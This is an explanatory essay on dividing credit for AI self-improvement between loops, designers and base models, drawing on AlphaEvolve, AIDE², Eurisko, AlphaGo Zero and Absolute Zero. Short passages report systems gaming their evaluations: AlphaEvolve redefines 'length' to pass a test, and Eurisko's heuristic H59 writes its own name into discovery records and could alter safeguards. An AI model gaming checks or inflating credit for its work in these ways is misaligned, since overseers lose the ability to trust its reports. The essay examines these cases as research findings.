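# How to divide credit for AI self-improvement between the loop and its designers

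## What it means to credit a loop or its designers

A self-improvement loop is a process in which an AI system generates changes to itself or to its outputs, evaluates them, and builds on those it keeps. In the 1960s, I. J. Good speculated about machines that design better machines. Language models that write working code have since made such loops routine to build. Some systems revise their own answers, some train on data they produced themselves, and some rewrite the program that runs them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on the subject, about three quarters of them from 2026.

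People write each loop's first program, decide what counts as better, build the test, and choose which changes the loop may make. A rising score therefore has several possible sources, which cannot be distinguished from the score alone. Dividing the credit matters to engineers choosing between a cleverer search and a better test, and to anyone forecasting whether AI will keep improving with fewer people involved.

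### The parts of a loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs by repeating a simple loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. The system picks some of the better programs and passes them to a language model, which writes altered versions (propose). A scoring program runs each new version and gives it a score (evaluate). The higher-scoring versions join the population, from which the system picks the next round's parents (select). The cycle repeats, often for thousands of model calls.

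The same steps work on an agent's own code. AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, improves a research agent, which is a language model plus the scaffold of code, prompts and tools that lets it work on a task over many steps. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which an outer agent read the earlier versions and their grades, then proposed a rewrite of the current best. The system ran the rewritten agent on a set of tasks at a fixed dollar budget, averaged its scores on data the agent could not see, and kept the rewrite only if it beat the current best's average. In eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people developed over two years, scores 0.749 on the same tasks.

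The eight days of machine work relied on the two years of human work they are compared with, because the production agent was also the outer agent, which wrote the rewrites. The starting agent was a pared-down version of an earlier Weco design, and Weco's researchers chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

A gain has to be real before anyone can be credited with it. Many loops accept any candidate that scores higher than the current version, a rule that *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) calls a greedy gate. Noise in the scores can make this rule accept a worse version, which later rounds then build on. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that even if no candidate is better than the start and scores differ only by independent random error, a loop that tries 99 candidates accepts 4.2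 changes on average, and its score rises. The three full runs of AIDE² accepted seven, four and two rewrites, so these counts alone are weak evidence of real improvement. Better evidence is that the final agent of the eight-day run beat its starting agent on four benchmarks not used for selection.

### What people supply

Designer input is anything that people give to the loop. It enters at every step:

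| Step | What happens | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The loop takes up a first program or agent | The goal, the starting program, the choice of base model |
| Propose | A model writes changed versions | Prompts, hints, worked examples, and the search space, i.e. which parts may change and how |
| Evaluate | A test scores each version | The tasks, the scoring code, the budget per trial |
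| Select | The loop keeps some versions and drops others | The acceptance rule and the rule for choosing parents |
| Repeat | The next round builds on what remains | The total budget, the decision to stop, and repairs between runs |

Some of these inputs, such as the search space, matter more than they appear to. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry and let the loop edit only one function, which took a fixed list of numbers describing a singularity and returned a rank. Such a loop may find an excellent way to combine the numbers on the list, but it cannot add new ones.

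Georgiev and his co-authors used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite grid is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane of *q*² points, with *q* a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then gave it a one-sentence hint that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, which is many more when *q* is large, but didn't tell it how to construct one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out on that order of points, and eventually matched the known bound.

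Other inputs never appear in the record of a run because people make them between runs. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The mathematicians usually started a short run, saw what went wrong, changed the setup and started again. One used a score that counted hyperplanes, which gave the search no sign of whether it was getting closer to a solution, so he and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial scores for near misses. Another found that the system had passed the test only by defining a new kind of list in which "length" meant something else. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, are unusually strict about work done between runs. They wrote three versions of their improvement procedure this way, and they classify those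 changes as "design work, not self-improvement". An account that begins with the last restart would omit all this work.

### The base model as a third contributor

Most current loops start from a pretrained language model, which learned programming tricks and mathematical results from text that other people wrote, in training that other people usually paid for. Choosing the model is a contribution by the loop's designers, but the model's knowledge came from neither the loop nor, directly, the designers. When the model proposes a standard optimization routine and the score jumps, the loop has selected the routine and the designers have built a loop that could use it, but neither invented it.

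How much this knowledge matters depends on the problem and on the rest of the system. When Georgiev and his co-authors tested models on one inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, did not benefit from larger models. Yang and Xu's robot agent learned to finish its tasks with fewer requests to its language model, but this improvement did not carry over to the one other model they tried, so what the loop had learned was partly specific to one base model.

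Researchers often hold the base model fixed, as Srikanth and colleagues did within each of their two loops. This is good practice because it keeps a change of model from being mistaken for an improvement in the agent. The model still contributes to every score in the comparison, including the starting score.

### Three questions in one

"Who deserves the credit?" combines the questions of whether a contribution was necessary, how large a share of the improvement it accounts for, and whether the improvement can continue. The answers can differ for the same system.

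The simplest test is necessity, or whether the system would have reached the result without a given input. The answer depends on how the result is stated. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the open-source system ShinkaEvolve on a problem of packing circles into a square. It reached an earlier published bound in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. So the hints weren't necessary for reaching the bound once, but they seem to have helped the system reach it reliably, though three runs per prompt is thin evidence. Necessity also doesn't determine how much credit each input deserves. Most loops achieve nothing without either the evaluator or the model that proposes changes, so if being necessary earned full credit, each would earn all of it.

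People usually want to divide credit into shares. Douglas Lenat, who built the self-modifying program Eurisko, judged the split for its best-known success to be 60/40. Assigning shares requires a stated gain and a starting point to measure it from. Even then, there may be no single right figure, for reasons shown in the table below.

Continuation is about whether the system would keep getting better if its designers walked away. Designers are often absent during a run, and AIDE² worked alone for its eight days. The difficulty comes when the score flattens, the loop finds a flaw in the test, or the goal is no longer worth pursuing. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly,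 for whatever revises the learning procedure, and allows that this may be a person. If the mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve get better at writing scoring functions, results will improve from month to month even if nothing inside the system gets better at improving. Luo and colleagues therefore don't count a designer's growing expertise as recursive self-improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues directly tested part of this question. They replaced the human-engineered agent running the loop with one the loop had produced, and gave each agent three runs of 50 steps from the same start. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the loop-produced agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one, and the researchers called the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. Even if the loop-produced agent had clearly won, people would still have chosen the tasks. In nearly all the work that Chen, Wang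 and Qu surveyed, people still audit the outcomes, and deciding what is worth pursuing remains a human bottleneck.

A loop that deserves most of the credit for a past gain therefore won't necessarily produce more gains. It may stop improving the system as soon as scores on its test can go no higher, while a loop that has contributed little may keep adding small gains for years.

### Why the shares need not add up

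Suppose researchers run a system in four ways, with or without the loop, and with or without an expert setup (a good starting program, a well-made prompt, and a carefully designed score). The numbers are invented.

| | Plain setup | Expert setup |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 20 | 35 |
| Loop | 30 | 60 |

The 20 points at the top left come from the base model and whatever minimal setup it needs to produce an answer. The remaining 40 points are the gain to divide between the loop and its designers.

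One way to divide credit is to remove each part from the full system in turn. Removing the loop lowers the score from 60 to 35, so the loop gets 25 points of credit. Removing the expert setup lowers it from 60 to 30, so the setup gets 30. These credits total 55 points, but the full system scores only 40 points more than a system with neither part. Another way is to start with neither part and add each one alone. The loop raises the score from 20 to 30 and gets 10 points, and the setup raises it from 20 to 35 and gets 15, which leaves 15 of the 40 points uncredited.

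Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The missing 15 points arise only when the loop and the setup are both present, so removing each in turn counts them twice, and adding each first leaves them out. This is an interaction, which means that two inputs together add more or less than the sum of what each adds alone. It might arise here because a loop that climbs toward a higher score gains more when the score rewards near misses. An interaction can also make the combined effect smaller than the sum. If the loop alone and the setup alone each reached 50, and both together reached 60, either could largely replace the other, and removing each in turn would credit each with only 10 points.

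Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem when they estimate what fraction of a disease a population would avoid if an exposure were absent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions for several exposures may sum to more than 100%.

The biologist Richard Lewontin saw a problem more basic than arithmetic. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 essay on genes and environment (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), he argued that when causes interact, nobody can meaningfully assign each its quantity of a single outcome. When two men both build a wall, we can divide the work by counting each man's bricks. But when one of them only prepares mortar for the other, Lewontin thought that comparing their volumes of material would make no sense. His objection applies to any bare statement that a loop "did 40% of the work", but not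 to the table. Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a record of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The four scores above are a small record of that kind, since they show what would happen under each arrangement. He also warned that shares shift with the range of conditions sampled. Here, a poorer "plain setup" would change every figure except the 35 and the 60.

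### Four methods

An ablation reruns the system with one input, such as the human examples, removed or replaced. It can show whether that input was necessary for a given result with everything else unchanged. But when inputs interact, the drop in performance does not measure the input's share of the credit.

A random-sampling baseline gives the same base model the same setup and budget as the loop, but draws candidates independently and keeps the best. Comparing the loop with this baseline can show whether the loop's feedback was necessary and how much it added in that setup. The comparison cannot measure the designers' contribution, because their inputs are the same on both sides.

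We can also measure how much information the designers supplied. This measure, called active information, compares a guided search's chance of success with a blind search's and expresses the ratio in bits. It is relevant to dividing credit, but it measures how much easier the guidance made the search, not how many points of the score the designers and the loop each earned.

A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. Calculating it requires a score for every combination of contributors, like the four in the table. The values always sum to the total gain, so they can be used as shares of credit, but the rule for dividing the interaction between contributors is a convention.

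None of the four is enough by itself to establish whether improvement would continue. An ablation comes closest if it removes the people, so that the loop runs with nobody to fix the test or restart the search, and measures how long it keeps improving.

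## Eurisko, 1981–82: a credit split made by judgement

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford University, entered the national tournament of a war game he had never played and won it with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped design. He won again in 1982 under changed rules. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%. He didn't base those figures on any measurement, but he described his own work and the program's in enough detail to show what the split might cover and which runs would have tested it.

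### How the program designed a fleet

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the Traveller series. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armor, fuel and weapons, and more than a hundred pages of rules set their costs and limits. Lenat chose the game partly because most battles are tactically trivial, so the better fleet usually wins.

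Eurisko began with a fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. It mutated this fleet by changing the number of ships, their size or their weapons, discarded variants that broke the rules, and simulated battles between the rest. Each battle lasted 2 to 30 minutes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports about 10,000 battles.

After each battle the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favored the winner. It checked these against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. The surviving rules then constrained later mutations, so changes that were random at first soon followed patterns such as "more ships" and "more armor". This use of rules to guide mutation separates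 Eurisko from plain mutation and selection, so any claim that the program learned to search better depends on it.

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Its design followed a rule that Eurisko had drawn from its battles, which was to choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. Other features came from accidents. In one simulation a bad fleet could not lose, because nothing could hit its last ship, a tiny and very agile lifeboat. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, and then searched for a ship that could destroy one.

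Many of the finds were loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

### What Lenat supplied

Lenat first added 146 concepts by hand. Each takes about half a page to describe, so describing them all takes about seventy pages. One could also try to estimate their information content in bits. The concepts ranged from particular weapons and kinds of damage to the general idea of a game. Three were heuristics, or rules of thumb, for managing a simulation: when to stop a battle, how to project the winner, and how to spot a fight that would never end.

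He also supplied the starting fleet, which probably contributed little to the final design. It resembled the fleets that most other players brought and was close to the design that the game's designers had found to be optimal with a linear programming model. Eurisko's final fleet differed from the starting fleet in almost every respect.

Lenat's reviews are harder to dismiss. Eurisko ran overnight on one or more Xerox computers, and each morning Lenat reviewed the results, deleting rules he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. By the time he wrote his paper in 1982, the program had used 1,300 hours of machine time. At one review every 12 hours or so, that is about 108 reviews, or fewer if several machines often ran at once. Not all of them can have preceded the first win. Lenat created the program's entry for one of the weapons on June 4, 1981, a month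 before the tournament. If the runs began around then, he had time for about thirty reviews before it.

### A record of who made what

Eurisko recorded where its concepts came from. It stored each concept as a unit, a data structure with named slots. The MyCreator slot held the name of the person who first typed the unit in or of the heuristic that first generated it, and other slots held the time and the method. The unit for the energy gun, for example, shows that Lenat created it at 16:19 on June 4 by editing the unit for a nuclear missile. According to Johnson, every MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name at the start. As the program ran, more and more of them contained the names of heuristics.

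Counting these names would be a nearly meaningless way to divide the credit. Eurisko automatically generated more than a hundred units, each of which added work on one hand-made concept to the program's task list and kept a record of that work. These units alone would have brought the program's total close to Lenat's before it had designed any good ships. The slot also names only the first creator, so it would not show that Lenat replaced a valid but slow factoring algorithm with a fast one in Eurisko's mathematics runs. A list of surviving units would omit the rules he deleted, although deleting rules was a large part of his contribution.

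Eurisko could also corrupt its record of who discovered what. One generated heuristic, H59, rose to a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. When Lenat's group examined it, they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard the group might add, so the group eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. A provenance record is useful evidence only if the loop cannot write to it freely.

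### Testing the 60/40 split

Lenat explained his figures by saying that Eurisko had come up with all the innovative designs and design rules and had recognized the significance of most of them. He had recognized the significance of the rest, and had noticed flawed rules that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before Eurisko corrected them. He thought it was more important than the split that neither could have won alone. Taken literally, that claim would point to equal shares under Shapley values.

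Both of Lenat's reasons concern the overnight runs and the morning reviews. He did not say whether his 60% also covered the 146 concepts or the years he had spent building Eurisko. If it did, 40% for the program looks generous, but if it covered only the reviews, 60% seems a lot, since by his own account he produced none of the innovative designs.

Lenat did not report a run without his reviews, which would be the obvious way to test how much they contributed. His explanation gives some reason to doubt that they were necessary. If Eurisko would eventually have corrected the flawed rules itself, then part of his contribution was speed, and more computers might have replaced some of it. But the tournament had a fixed date, and a program that needed another two months would have missed it.

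He did not report a random-search control either. He argued instead that with 50 parameters and about ten values for each, a single ship has around 10^50 possible designs, so any systematic or Monte Carlo (random) analysis was unlikely to succeed. This is a good argument against trying every fleet, and probably against drawing fleets blindly. It is much weaker against a simple loop that mutates the starting fleet at random and keeps the winners, because that loop, like Eurisko, builds on its earlier successes. Finding out what Eurisko's learned rules added would require comparing it with such a loop.

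The closest thing to that comparison comes from another of Eurisko's domains, a simulation of evolving animals. Lenat wrote that evolution there made almost no progress with random mutation but progressed rapidly once heuristic rules guided it. He gave no figures in the paper, and a result about animals' fur and fat layers may not carry over to warships. The designers' linear programming model is also weak evidence against ordinary search. A linear model can only roughly represent a stepped rule, such as one that cuts a crew to the next power of ten, so it may have missed the loopholes that Eurisko exploited.

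Most of the other players brought about twenty large ships and lost within minutes. But the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to Eurisko's, though less extreme, with heavy armor, low agility and few large weapons. Lenat did not say how its owner came up with it. If the owner worked by hand, a person had found much of the winning design without Eurisko, and the program's advantage was only the difference between the top two fleets.

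The difference between them was largely the ship that nobody could hit. Before the final began, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, he could leave only this ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and in effect restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered. Lenat made this argument himself, though the ship had come out of a simulation.

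### The second win

The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which removed most of the features that had made the first fleet strong. They prohibited repairs, for example, so the unhittable ship lost nearly all its value. Eurisko's new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armor, almost the reverse of the year before, and it also won. The second win counts against the idea that the program had stumbled on one lucky design.

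The second year also provides the best evidence that the loop had accumulated something useful. Many of the specific design rules were now useless or illegal, but Lenat wrote that most of the general ones still held. The "nearly extreme" rule quickly led to a ship with practically no defense, which played a key part in the new fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, and that in the first year the program could not have settled on a winning fleet in a week.

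Lenat, however, had also had a year to learn. He knew that the game rewarded loopholes, and he had a working simulator and a morning routine. Running a fresh copy of Eurisko, with the same 146 concepts but none of the learned rules, could have shown how much of the saved time was due to those rules. Lenat reported no such run, and he did not compete a third time, which could have provided more evidence. He told Johnson that he stayed away in 1983 because the organizers had threatened to discontinue the event if he entered and won.

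### The dispute over AM

Researchers were meanwhile arguing over a similar question about AM, Eurisko's predecessor. AM, the subject of Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis, started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics. It arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Lenat at first thought its power came from the heuristics.

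Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider complaint, that AI researchers were building impressive programs whose theoretical content they did not make clear. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Nobody can divide credit for a discovery among the parts of a program if its workings are unclear.

Lenat and Brown responded in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which gave a crucial role to how a program represents its concepts. Lenat had already explained the mechanism in his Eurisko paper. AM defined each concept by a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and often made new concepts by altering that code. One definition tests whether something is a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout produces a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp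 has close ties to mathematics, so small edits to mathematical definitions often produced other meaningful ones.

Seen this way, Lenat wrote, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke", and he thanked John McCarthy, who created Lisp, and the logician Alonzo Church. Part of the credit therefore belonged to people who had never worked on AM, much as a base model brings other people's knowledge into a loop today. The advantage faded as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Random-looking edits stopped producing sensible results, and by Johnson's account the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10%.

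Eurisko could not improve its own heuristics until this problem was fixed. Over six years Lenat, later with some help from the program, split the large blocks of code in each heuristic into many specialized slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to three. Edits to heuristics yielded a high percentage of useful new ones only after this change. The redesign was a major human contribution to the Traveller wins, but Lenat does not mention it in his reasons for the 60/40 split.

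Ken Haase, who partially rebuilt both programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the Lisp explanation correct but incomplete. Haase (1986) pointed out in *Discovery Systems* that multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting point, and that an exhaustive search would eventually have found it. He gave at least as much credit to the way AM formed new concepts and then used them to find more. But in a later paper, also called *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) identified a human contribution at the most celebrated step. AM had produced a class of lists containing only repetitions of the symbol T, and Lenat connected it to numbers when he named it "Numbers".

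Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had tested any of these explanations with a rigorous experiment. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts generated so many interesting ones that the heuristics hardly mattered. As evidence he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had applied a set of operators by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms, among other concepts. Shen's result shows that a search can reach many of the same concepts without AM's heuristics if a person chooses the operators well. Because Shen used his own operators, it does not prove that the heuristics contributed nothing to AM. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from AM*, found that very little later work had built on the program.

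### A replication nobody has reported

Someone could still run a test like Shen's on the fleets. The LessWrong forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposed trying standard machine learning and genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection. The poster suspected that the win revealed more about the game than about Eurisko, because any computer that simulated enough battles might find a winning fleet. If ordinary methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko had something special. One commenter thought that even 40% was probably too much credit for the program, since Lenat had an interest in promoting it. Another suspected that much of the benefit came from automating tedious bookkeeping. Neither commenter offered a measurement, and the discussion contains no replication.

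For decades the lack of source code was an obstacle. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were in a Stanford archive, along with files related to Traveller that were harder to sort out. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system of the time. A listing of the 1981 fleet also survives, so a new search would have a known opponent. The most informative experiment would give three versions the same starting fleet and number of battles: one that mutates at random and keeps the winners, one that also learns rules, and one that learns rules with a person reviewing them. No completed attempt is known.

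## AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero: removing the human examples

Lenat reported no run of Eurisko without his morning reviews, but DeepMind ran this kind of ablation in 2017, when it removed the human games its Go program, AlphaGo, had learned from. The new program was stronger than AlphaGo. Researchers have since removed board symmetries, game rules, human-written problems and, in 2026, the pretrained model. Dividing credit from these experiments is hard because of interactions, and also because the researchers usually replaced what they removed, most often with a great deal of computing.

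### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. It had learned to choose moves by predicting those of human experts, and it used hand-designed features of the board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that takes in only the positions of the stones and learns entirely from games against itself.

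AlphaGo Zero starts with a neural network whose weights are random. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move (**p**) and an estimate of who will win (*v*). The loop then repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue (Monte Carlo tree search). Each simulation favors moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The number of times the simulations choose each move gives a new set of probabilities (**π**), which are usually better than the network's own.
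2. The program plays both sides of a game, drawing its moves from **π**. The rules determine the winner (*z*).
3. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
4. Each new version plays 400 games against the best version so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best version plays the next 25,000 training games.

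The network learns to imitate the search, which plays better than the network alone, and as the network improves, so does the next search. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself without human intervention. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match.

This score is weak evidence about the effect of the human games, because the team also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, adopted a newer design from image recognition (a residual network), and simplified the search. To measure the effects of the first two changes, they trained four networks, one for each combination, on the same set of games. The residual design added more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, and merging the networks added around 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's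 final version, which had a larger network and 40 days of training, rated 1,446 points above the AlphaGo that beat Lee. These figures come from different experiments, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they suggest that people's choices about network design produced a large part of the improvement.

For a better test of the human games, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours. Human games were therefore not necessary to play this well. The test doesn't show how useful they were, because one network had a fixed collection of games to imitate, while the other could use computing to generate millions of new games in their place, with a search before every move.

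In another comparison, the program trained on human games also learned by self-play. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the older program's hand-designed features and fast simulated playouts. The final version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. One or more of these three human-supplied inputs may have held Master back, but the match doesn't show which.

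Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go still built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, the scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and its symmetries. They left out tree search, presumably because it works for other games too. The final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. People wrote the search procedure and the loop trained the network that guides it, so neither deserves sole credit for the 2,130-point difference.

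### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind took out more inputs in two later systems. At each step, other things stayed or grew:

| System | Removed | Stayed | Put in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-designed features, playouts | Rules, symmetries, grid-shaped network, tree search, tuning of the search settings | 4.9 million games of self-play in three days |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries, the contest between new and best versions, tuning for each game | Rules, grid-shaped network, tree search, most settings from AlphaGo Zero | 21 million games of Go in 34 hours |
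| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Rules outside the search, grid-shaped network, tree search | A learned model of the game, and a longer board history in chess |

Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero made eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did not do this because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack these symmetries. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this result interesting, and it does show that a program can play superhuman Go without using the symmetries. But AlphaZero played more than four times as many training games, on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, although it ran only half as many simulations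 per move. Using the symmetries may have saved AlphaGo Zero a lot of computing. To find out how much, someone would have to train the same program with and without them, using the same amount of computing each time.

AlphaZero also inherited settings tuned for Go. An automatic procedure had chosen AlphaGo Zero's search settings to make it play Go well, and AlphaZero's designers reused most of them for Go, chess and shogi. The chess and shogi results are therefore better evidence that game-specific tuning was unnecessary. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program.

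AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each simulated move, which moves were legal, and whether the game had ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all three uses with a neural network that learned to predict what mattered for choosing a move. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network.

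The team described this as playing without any knowledge of the rules, which is true of the search. But software outside the search still applied the rules to the real games, supplied the legal moves in the current position, and determined who had won. For chess, the designers also gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without progress, so whoever chose 100 presumably had this rule in mind and used the input to restore some of the human knowledge that had been removed from the search.

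### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought DeepMind had removed much less than it claimed. The AlphaGo Zero paper described the program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treated an agent's abilities as a function of its built-in algorithms, forms of representation, and knowledge, together with its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing built in, but AlphaGo Zero had tree search, the rules of Go, the board's symmetries, and convolution, which lets a network recognize the same pattern anywhere on the board.

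DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus thought it plausible that this program could not have mastered Go, and inferred that AlphaGo's strength came partly from the extra structure. He did not test this, but the results for tree search and network design support his inference. He also predicted that a system that could play both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either program had.

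MuZero is the best evidence against that prediction. One algorithm matched or beat AlphaZero at three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games, with less built-in knowledge of any particular game than AlphaZero had. Marcus was still partly right. MuZero needed general machinery that AlphaZero lacked, including the learned model and a way to handle points scored during play, and its designers chose different inputs and search lengths for Atari. They also kept tree search and convolution. When they trained a version on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with a standard method that used no search, it learned more slowly and scored much lower. This result supports Marcus's broader argument but counts against his example, because he had written that tree search was of little value in Atari games.

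DeepMind therefore showed that its programs could do without most human knowledge of a particular game, but they still used human knowledge of how to search and learn, which is just as much a contribution from the designers. Marcus also warned that success with little built-in structure on one class of tasks is weak evidence about other classes, so experiments on games could not settle how far language models depend on human examples.

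### Absolute Zero's loop

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by giving it problems with known answers, usually collected by people, and training it to make successful responses more likely. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human-collected problems with coding tasks that a single language model invents and then solves.

Every task involves a short Python program, an input and its output. The model has to predict the output (deduction), find an input that produces a given output (abduction), or write the program from examples and a short description (induction). To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model reads a few of its earlier tasks and follows instructions to write something different. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description for it.

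A Python executor, software that runs code, then tests the proposal. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. It computes the output of the remaining programs, so each task has a correct answer that neither a person nor the model supplied. The model then tries to solve the task, the executor checks its answer, and training updates the model as both proposer and solver.

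The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the model solves a task in a fraction *r* of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − *r*, or nothing if *r* is 0 or 1. The proposer therefore earns most for tasks that the model rarely solves. The researchers started the loop with one example, the identity function, which returns its input. They noted that the base model could have started without it, so this human example hardly matters.

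The Absolute Zero paper scored each model by averaging its results on coding and mathematics benchmarks. After Absolute Zero training, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, rose from 39.8 to 46.8, and a variant with more training on code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The variant finished 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems, which used 57,000 of them. But that model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and from the same start Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind it. Absolute Zero finished half a point ahead of another model with that start, which used 8,500 human-collected problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while training on human-collected problems gained 4.5. A large gain therefore did not require human-collected problems, but Absolute Zero's lead over the best model trained on them depended on the choice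 of base model.

### What the ablations can and cannot divide

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the loop, using the plain Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, before the loop | 39.8 |
| Full loop | 46.8 |
| No training of the proposer | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

The loop kept 5.6 of its 7 points of gain even when the model was not trained to set tasks. Most of the gain came from practice on tasks the model could already invent with a suitable prompt.

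Removing proposer training lowers the score by 1.4 points, removing the earlier tasks lowers it by 3, and removing induction lowers it by 3. These drops can't be treated as shares of the gain, because they add up to 7.4 points, more than the whole gain, even without counting solver training or the executor. The researchers reported one score per version, so the excess may come from noise as well as from interactions. Removing abduction after induction lowers the score by only another half a point, but we can't infer from this how much removing abduction alone would lower it.

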